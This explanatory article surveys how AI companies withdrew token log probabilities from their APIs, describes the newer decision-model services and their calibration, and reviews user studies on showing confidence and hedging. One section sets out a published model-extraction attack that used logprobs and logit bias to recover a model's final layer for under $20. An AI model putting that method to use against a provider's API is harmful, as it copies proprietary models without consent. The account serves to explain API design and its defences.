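OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists log probabilities, custom temperatures and turning reasoning off as unsupported in GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Turning reasoning off had made logprobs available in GPT-5.1 to 5.4. Developers can still ask GPT-6 Astra the same question several times and compare the answers, but they can't raise the temperature to vary the answers more. The changelog entries for later models, including GPT-6.1 Sol in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, don't mention logprobs.

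OpenAI has announced that it will shut down its older models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5.1 on 1 April. Its transcription models that return logprobs are due to close on 26 February. The API reference still describes the logprobs setting, with a warning that support differs between models. A company that has built a confidence score on one of the closing models will have to replace the score along with the model, or switch to another supplier.

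### Google, Anthropic and the rest

Google's change became known in a similar way. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that neither model returned logprobs through either of Google's two APIs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug, a deliberate decision, or something Google planned to reverse. The reply was that it was "currently WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". This leaves open whether Google plans to reverse the change.

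As of 2025, Anthropic's API for Claude had never offered logprobs. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek returned logprobs for its ordinary chat model but gave an error if a developer requested them from its reasoning model, R1. The API reference of xAI, which makes Grok, listed settings for logprobs in 2025, but a model may not support every listed setting, as the GPT-5 models show.

DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the error affects only people who use DeepSeek's service. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, including OpenAI's own gpt-oss models, on their own hardware can record the probability of every token, including the reasoning tokens. GPT-6 Astra's weights are not public, so developers cannot get around its restriction this way. They could pass Astra's answers through an open model, as GLTR did with any text, but the result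 would measure how predictable the answers were for the open model rather than for Astra.

| Product | Logprobs for developers | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Yes, until 14 January 2027 | Late 2026 |
| o1-preview and GPT-5 | No | 2024 and 2025 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | Yes | 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4, reasoning off | Partly, with errors | 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 3 September 2026 |
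| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash | No | 2026 |
| Claude | No | 2025 |
| DeepSeek's own service | Yes for chat, no for R1 | January 2025 |
| Grok | Listed in the API reference | 2025 |
| Open-weight models on one's own hardware | Yes, reasoning included | 2026 |

### Stated reasons and guesses

OpenAI's changelog gives no reason for leaving logprobs out of GPT-6 Astra, and the reply on Google's forum gives none for Gemini 3. The reply's phrase "working as intended" indicates only that the omission was deliberate. The explanations in circulation come from outsiders or from the companies' statements on other matters.

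The best-documented concern is copying, because logprobs can reveal part of a model, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024. A language model's last layer multiplies a hidden state of, say, 1,024 numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce about 50,000 logits. Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same 1,024 patterns. Somebody who collects enough lists can count the patterns, which gives the size of the hidden state, and can then work out the table, apart from a choice of coordinates.

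The attack worked even though the API listed only a few tokens per step, because developers could also add a bias to any token's logit. A large bias pushes an unlikely token into the list, so the attackers could go through the vocabulary a few tokens at a time. They extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Stopping people from combining the bias with logprobs is enough to do this.

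The attack recovers only one layer, a small part of a model, and OpenAI released GPT-4o with logprobs two months after the paper came out, so the attack can't be the whole reason companies later withdrew them. Companies may worry more about rivals training models to imitate theirs. Hinton and colleagues showed that a small network learns well from a large one's probabilities. Text alone gives a rival one token per position, while logprobs give up to 20 tokens with their probabilities. Withholding logprobs makes imitation less efficient, but a rival can still train on the text.

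Hidden reasoning is another possible explanation. When OpenAI launched o1, it said it would hide the raw reasoning, partly for competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor what the model wrote there. Each entry in a list of logprobs includes the token's text, so returning logprobs for the reasoning would reveal it. But OpenAI could still return them for the visible answer. A user in the GPT-5 thread also points out that gpt-5-chat, which doesn't reason, returned no logprobs either. The user's own theory, also a guess, is that OpenAI had been running a separate calculation to keep its special control tokens out of the lists, and dropped the feature to avoid the extra work.

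The companies may also have decided that the numbers are misleading, since a reasoning model's final answer often gets a probability close to 1 even when other runs would have given a different answer. If so, the developer who lost logprobs with GPT-5 mini may not have lost much. But OpenAI had already warned in its recipe that the numbers measure certainty and not correctness, and it could have repeated that warning instead of withdrawing them.

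The pattern of withdrawals doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, because the newest models are both the most worth copying and the ones that reason before they answer.

### Jev and the Decisions API

OpenAI's 2023 recipe had mostly used logprobs for questions with fixed answers. Developers can now buy probabilities for such questions without getting logprobs.

The first widely noticed service of this kind was Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in mid-September 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that Jev reads text, as a language model does, but returns numbers instead of text. TypeSafe calls it a "System One model", while Willison and many others call it a "decision model". OpenAI followed with a beta of its Decisions API on 6 October and a general release on 22 October. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper of the two GPT-6 models OpenAI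 had released in late September.

Both services accept the same kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Jev's name | OpenAI's name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a condition true? | Noul | Predicate | A probability from 0 to 1 |
| Which of these options fits? | Choice | Choice | The chosen option, with a probability |
| Where does this fall on a scale? | Score | Score | A rating against levels that the developer describes |

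("Noul" is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for yes-or-no outcomes.)

Ganglani (2026), in *OpenAI Decisions API Tutorial [2026]*, gives an example with all three. A customer writes that a package arrived cracked, that the screen is shattered, and that they need a refund. The developer sends this message once, with a predicate for whether the customer wants a refund, a choice between shipping damage, billing, setup help and other, and a three-level severity score. The developer describes each level. For instance, "high" means an unusable device or a safety risk.

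For a predicate, the model returns the estimated probability that the condition is true. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and the model returned a probability of 0.0. This score covers the whole answer, and because the model writes no text, the developer has no token probabilities to combine.

Writing no text also saves time and money. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the service is up to ten times faster than GPT-6 Luna through the ordinary API. One request can contain 400 questions about the same material. OpenAI charges 10 cents per million input tokens and Jev charges 4.2 cents. Neither charges for output.

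Customers use the scores to decide which cases a person should check, much as translation companies use quality estimates. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), Box, which stores documents for businesses, told OpenAI that it classifies them with the Decisions API and sends the less certain cases to a person. Box found no loss of accuracy compared with the ordinary API, but it tested only 30 insurance certificates.

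Google launched a similar service on 11 November. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) advertises "fast, calibrated multimodal decisions" and up to 1,000 questions in one pass. Google, like OpenAI, now sells probabilities for fixed questions after ending logprobs for some of its main models. This would fit any of the outsiders' explanations, because a single probability is much less useful to someone copying a model than 20 probabilities for every token, it doesn't expose any reasoning, and the company can train it to match the facts. Neither company has said it planned this.

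### Are the new probabilities calibrated?

TypeSafe promises that Jev's answers come with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores", and says it used a form of reinforcement learning designed for this. OpenAI's developer guide is more cautious and, as quoted in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* (Levin, 2026), recommends setting thresholds with labelled examples from one's own application. Developers would need such examples less if they could take a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being correct, because they could then set the threshold according to how harmful each kind of mistake is, as with a spam filter.

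Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no company can keep TypeSafe's promise for every customer. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model, and Jev gives the same message the same probability whoever sends it. Suppose that messages of a certain kind are 7/3 times as common in spam as in genuine mail. At a company where half of all mail is spam, 70% of these messages are spam. At a company where one message in ten is spam, the odds are

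1/9 × 7/3 = 7/27

which is a probability of about 21%. If Jev gives these messages 0.7, it is calibrated for the first company and badly overconfident for the second.

The argument is right, but it applies to every classifier that doesn't know how common each answer is, and the title overstates it. A developer can say in the question that spam is rare, although someone would have to test whether Jev takes this into account properly. They can also recalibrate the scores with their own examples, as Molas recommends.

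Tests of Jev support the recommendation. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, used it to sort messages from a public dataset into 77 categories, for less than ten cents in total. Jev was right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, but only 44% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. Fitting a single temperature to 50 labelled messages reduced the calibration error by only a third.

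In *Beyond Ranking*, Lin (2026) had Jev judge whether documents were relevant to search queries and compared the results with human judgements. In one collection, only 66% of the query-document pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. A two-parameter correction, fitted to 2,257 pairs from an earlier collection of the same kind, removed much of the error, so the correction carried over at least to similar data. After it was applied, Jev had a better Brier score than the four older models in the comparison, mainly because it was better at separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Like the overconfident score in the first section, Jev's original scores ranked documents well but needed correction.

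Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested how well six decision models identified which of 100 logs from an automated apartment-rental assistant contained a mistake, such as a failed booking. OpenAI's service separated good logs from bad ones best. It was also one of three that, at some threshold, caught at least 80% of the known failures while at least 80% of their warnings were correct. Husain and Saha warn against simply using the default threshold of 0.5, because a model that gave every failure 0.40 and every good log 0.10 would separate them perfectly but catch no failures at that threshold.

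Something similar happened on a small scale when Levin tried Google's model on 20 invented support tickets, ten of them about billing. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would have missed two of the billing tickets. One was a question about what happens to extra users when a plan runs out of seats (scored 0.415), and the other was a request for last year's statements for an audit (0.406). A slightly lower threshold would have caught both. Levin considers 20 tickets far too few to choose a threshold, and suggests labelling at least 100 to 150 examples of each answer.

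Google's response also has a field called "confidence" next to the probability. In the one response that Levin prints in full, the two numbers are identical to the last digit.

These services may not all return graded probabilities. Owen (2026) reports in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* that, according to Willison, Jev and OpenAI answer yes-or-no questions with 1.0 or 0.0, while Google's model gave values such as 0.92 and 0.05. That can't be true of all questions, because Husain and Saha could hardly have tuned a threshold for OpenAI's service if every score had been 0 or 1. Willison may have asked easy questions, like the one about the pelicans. But a developer whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1 has little basis for setting a threshold, and should look at the scores on some difficult cases first.

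### How much of this is new

Like the older classifiers, decision models choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability, which a program compares with a threshold. They also have the weakness that Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers, and the same simple corrections help.

A spam filter needs thousands of marked messages to learn what spam is, and can then recognise only spam, whereas a decision model starts from a description in ordinary language, so the same model can sort both bank messages and insurance certificates. Molas considers this the main reason to use Jev. Developers still need labelled examples to check the probabilities, but 50 or a few hundred may be enough.

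These services show the developer less than logprobs do. A choice question returns nothing about answers that the developer didn't list, so a poor set of options can produce a confident choice of the least bad one. The services also don't score text that a chatbot has written. A developer could send a chatbot's reply to the Decisions API with the question "Is this answer correct?", but that is P(True) with a different model as the judge. Husain and Saha's test was similar and went fairly well, though a failed booking is visible in the log itself. By contrast, the judge would have to know the correct notice period to notice that a reply about a tenant's rights cites the wrong one.

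### What users of the apps see

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps don't show token probabilities. Each displays a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check its answers. The notice is the same whether the model would repeat an answer every time or change it on the next attempt. Like the constant score of 0.60 in the first section, it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

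Users can still ask for a stated confidence or repeat the question in a new conversation, with the limits described in the previous section.

Google has tried something that looks more like GLTR. In 2023, it added a button to Bard (now the Gemini app) that checks an answer against Google Search. The app highlights a statement in green if the search finds similar content, and in orange if it finds different content or nothing relevant. The colours are based on web pages rather than the model's probabilities, so they can expose a mistake that the model would repeat with high confidence, unless the pages contain the same mistake.

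## What people do when confidence is shown to them

A chatbot app could replace its general warning by colouring doubtful words, printing a percentage, or beginning an answer with "I'm not sure". Research on an older kind of system gives some reason to expect this to work. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 people made predictions with the help of a classifier that was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for the participants alone. When they could see its confidence, they trusted it more if the score was above 80% and seemed to trust it less if it was below 60%. Without the scores, they trusted it about equally whatever its confidence.

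A classifier gives each prediction one score, and Watson's on-screen bars showed one for each answer. A chatbot's reply may contain twenty claims and several hundred tokens, so a designer has to decide what to score as well as how to display it. Some experiments with language models showed people real token probabilities, some showed scores from another method, and some showed signals the researchers had made up. Experiments with made-up signals can test how people react to a display, but not whether a model's own scores would help them.

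### Highlights based on token probabilities

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model. Every programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a probability below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked other programmers to fix the same solutions, and they highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. They chose 0.694 so that both kinds of highlight would cover about the same amount of code.

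| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit. When the likely edits were highlighted, programmers finished significantly faster than when low-probability tokens were highlighted, and they added significantly less code than when nothing was highlighted. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance in a study of this size.

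One task shows why the two kinds of highlight worked so differently. Codex's code for converting a number to base 7 added a needless 0 to every result. That 0 was the only token highlighted as a likely edit. The low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return". There are many good ways to begin a function or name a variable, so each gets a modest probability even though any would work. In another solution, Codex used the keyword "end", which Python doesn't have, and the low-probability highlights didn't mark it. The token may have been a likely continuation of code that had already gone wrong.

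The programmers seem to have noticed the difference between the two kinds of highlighting. They left 77% of the low-probability tokens unchanged without highlighting and 74% with it. For the likely edits, highlighting reduced the share left unchanged from 54% to 35%. The edit predictions were a best case, because they came from people who had fixed exactly the same code. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has seen before.

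Token probabilities did help in a search experiment. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of SUVs by the ratio of cargo space to length. An assistant built on GPT-3 looked up the measurements. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements marked in red if their main token had a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements marked in green.

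All three groups did well on two easy pairs. On a third pair, for which the assistant often gave a wrong measurement, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. The groups with colours did better mostly because more people asked follow-up questions. Among people whose first question covered the whole comparison and got a wrong answer, 2 of 19 in the plain-text group asked a meaningful follow-up, compared with 15 of 31 in the groups with colours.

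The probabilities were real, but the researchers designed the third task so that the mistakes would come with low probabilities. They also put the correct measurements into a hidden prompt for every query in that task except the first, so people who asked again usually got the right figures. In ordinary use, a second query might repeat the mistake. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people act on a correct warning, but it doesn't measure how often token probabilities provide one.

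The choice of what to colour probably mattered too. A car's cargo space has one right value, and the participants needed it for their decision. In the code, highlights had marked harmless choices of wording, and colouring only the measurements avoided most of these.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw the answers alone. Another saw each word coloured by its real token probability, with darker red for less probable words. A third saw a bar showing the model's stated confidence in the whole answer, and a fourth saw a diagram of the model's arguments, each with a score based on stated confidence.

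People with the heatmap agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw only the answers. They were no more accurate (64.8% compared with 65.7%) because they also agreed more with its mistakes. In the paper's text, estimated agreement rose from 83% to 89% for right answers and from 52% to 57% for wrong ones, though a table in the same paper gives 47% to 58% for wrong answers. People may have agreed with more wrong answers because most words in a fluent answer have a high probability. A wrong answer would then be mostly pale on the heatmap, which people could take as a sign that it was right.

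People who saw the diagram opened a link for only 32% of their answers, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they also searched the web less. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking, and it didn't make them more accurate. The four displays also differed in appearance and in how the scores were computed, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these effects.

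### Colours that match the facts

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) avoided unreliable scores by working from the correct answer. In the first experiment, 104 IBM employees read a reply about Beyoncé's films next to a source text that they were told to accept as accurate. The researchers wrote the reply, about half of which was wrong, and set its factuality scores by hand. In the second, another 104 employees read a medical or human-resources answer, and software scored each part by its similarity to a correct version. Neither experiment used token probabilities, and a chatbot could compute the similarity scores only if it had a reliable text to compare its answer with.

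Each participant first saw the answer without markings, and then in six designs. The designs used three kinds of marking, each applied to phrases in one version and to single words in another. The first kind coloured every part of the answer on a scale from red to green, the second coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, and the third attached a number to every part.

In the first experiment, trust was 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 7 without markings and between 3.21 and 3.62 with them. In the second, it rose from 2.75 to 3.67 with the most trusted design, which coloured every phrase. Every design raised trust significantly except the one that put numbers on single terms.

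The question was about trust in the system, and a system that correctly marks its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't, even if its answer is just as wrong. Do and colleagues also split the participants by how accurate they had first thought the plain answer was. In the first experiment, the 87 people who had rated its accuracy at the midpoint or lower gained trust, while the 17 who had rated it higher lost some. The researchers take this as a sign that the colours moved trust towards the right level.

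That evidence is weak. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more average one the next time, whatever they see in between. The second experiment had the same pattern, but only 13 people were in the group that lost trust. Participants rated the designs but never had to use them to find the mistakes. The scores were accurate by construction, so the greater trust was justified. If the same colours showed raw token probabilities, people might trust them just as much with less justification.

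### Hedging in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in its text. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers added hedges to a randomly chosen half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The hedges therefore did not depend on the model's confidence or on whether an answer was right.

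| Questions answered correctly | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with general hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by 8.9 percentage points. General hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People without AI did best overall, which is less surprising given that the AI was no more accurate than chance.

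A random hedge can't tell anybody which answers to doubt. It helped because it made people more cautious about a system that deserved caution, and some participants said that the hedges had prompted them to open the links or search for themselves. With a better system, the same caution could be harmful. In the group with general hedges, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, and these effects stay the same, the gains and losses balance when

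11.7p = 15.2(1 − p)

This gives a p of about 0.57, so random hedges in general terms would do more harm than good if the AI were right more than 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 70%. An accurate chatbot should hedge only when it has some sign that an answer is doubtful, and the confidence that models state in words varies widely in how reliably it indicates doubt.

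Companies that sell chatbots may also not want effective hedges. On a five-point scale, people rated their willingness to use the system at 3.25 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges. General hedges, which did less to prevent mistakes, did not cause this drop.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) began by showing invented confidence displays to eight Americans aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

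These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who takes "85% confident" on a drug dose as a probability will expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, but someone who thinks it means the dose has been checked will see no need to look it up. A token probability means none of these things, so a display that just printed one would probably add to the confusion.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot lacks confidence, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment or games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways respondents checked an answer. They more often looked for information online or read the chatbot's sources.

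Finally, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with no indicator or with one of five invented ones:

- a small label for high or low confidence
- a more prominent bubble with the same information
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
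- source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

Among people who saw a confidence indicator, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right answers scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence levels were invented, but they affected people's judgement about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small. The type of indicator also mattered little, with small labels earning 0.13 standard deviations more trust than percentages.

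The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator made no significant difference to trust, while trust in right and wrong answers differed by 1.9 standard deviations. This is expected, because an indicator adds little once people know whether the answer is right. Indicators may still be useful in everyday use, where people have to decide whether to trust an answer before anyone tells them if it is right.

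Trust fell more after high confidence than after low confidence, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41 when averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues conclude that chatbots should err on the side of caution, because people punish a confident mistake more than a correct answer given with low confidence. Part of the difference in lost trust may arise because people who saw high confidence had more trust to lose. The experiment also couldn't test whether people learn from experience how reliable the indicator is, since each person saw only one screenshot.

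### False alarms and missed errors

When most claims are true, even a fairly good system for highlighting likely errors will highlight many true claims. Suppose a chatbot writes a report with 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the system highlights 7 of the wrong claims and 18 of the 90 right ones. Then 18 of the 25 highlighted claims are right.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
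| Highlighted | 7 | 18 | 25 | 28% |
| Not highlighted | 3 | 72 | 75 | 4% |

The highlighting is informative, because a highlighted claim is seven times as likely to be wrong as an unhighlighted one. But nearly three quarters of the highlighted claims are correct, and three wrong claims are not highlighted.

Whether the highlights help depends on what the reader would have done without them. A reader who would have checked nothing can now find 7 errors with 25 checks. This is the main argument for displaying confidence. The SUV experiment supports it, since most people who saw plain text never questioned the wrong measurement. A reader who would have checked all 100 claims but now checks only the highlighted ones saves 75 checks and misses 3 errors.

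Some people treat unmarked text as safe. One programmer in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." Highlights also can't mark something that is missing. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted 0 was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine programmers who had that highlight submitted code with this flaw. The highlight didn't prevent the oversight, but it may not have caused it either, because the share was similar among programmers who didn't have the highlight.

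How many claims are worth checking depends on the harm an error would do. If a check always reveals an error, it is worth making when the chance of an error times the harm is greater than the effort of checking. A highlighted claim has a 28% chance of being wrong, so the harm has to be more than about 3.6 times the effort. An unhighlighted claim has a 4% chance, so the harm has to be more than 25 times the effort. For advice on watering a snake plant, checking the highlighted claims is probably enough. The harm from a wrong drug dose can easily be more than 25 times the effort of looking it up, so every dose is worth checking, highlighted or not.

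False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. If only 10 claims in 1,000 are wrong, and the marker still highlights 70% of errors and 20% of correct claims, it will highlight 7 errors and 198 correct claims. Only 3.4% of the highlights would mark errors, and many readers would stop looking at them. One programmer had already decided that the low-probability highlights were noise and ignored them all.

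A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. In the report with 100 claims, a stricter marker might highlight only 6 claims, 4 of them wrong, and leave another 6 errors unmarked. The thresholds in the experiments are little help in choosing one. Vasconcelos and colleagues picked 0.694 to equalise the amount of highlighted code, and the 50% cut-off in the SUV experiment suited a task that the experiment's designers had built themselves. As with decision models, a developer should set the threshold using labelled examples from the actual product.

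### Choosing what to show

The evidence favours marking phrases or individual facts. Programmers disliked a single score for a whole piece of code because it didn't help them find the error. Among the IBM employees in the first experiment by Do and colleagues, 53% preferred markings on phrases and 27% preferred them on single terms. A phrase is often about as long as a claim, so readers can look it up, but they can't check a word like "the". The display can still use token probabilities if the software leaves out the tokens that don't matter, as it did with the cars.

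People's opinions of numbers depended on how many they were shown. For a single score on a whole answer, most of the people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred a percentage to "high" or "low" because it seemed more exact. The programmers almost unanimously rejected exact values for individual tokens as too much to take in. In the second experiment by Do and colleagues, participants found an answer harder to check with a number on every term than with no markings, rating ease at 3.57 out of 7 with the numbers and 4.81 without. A single percentage for an answer seems reasonable if the developer has calibrated it and explains that it is the chance that the answer is right.

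Colour is better for directing attention within a text, though it isn't clear how many colours to use. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), the published version of the SUV study, reports that schemes with more than two colours worked less well in pilot tests. But the IBM employees preferred a full scale from red to green, and some programmers wanted graded shading so that they could start with the most doubtful parts. The pilot tests probably deserve more weight, because people's preferences don't show whether they would catch more mistakes. Voice assistants have no text to colour, so words are the natural choice for them, and the results for first-person hedges suggest that small differences in wording matter.

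Microsoft, whose researchers worked on several of these studies, includes highlighting in its advice to designers. Its *Uncertainty highlighting* describes marking low-probability tokens as a way to show how well a system works, and cites the SUV experiment. Its *Visual uncertainty highlighting* recommends marking likely edits for code. On both pages, the company warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them with the system's actual users. These tests should count how many wrong answers people accept and how many right ones they reject. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people were about as confident in the AI with the heatmap as without it, so a survey about confidence would not have shown that they agreed with wrong answers more often when they saw the heatmap.
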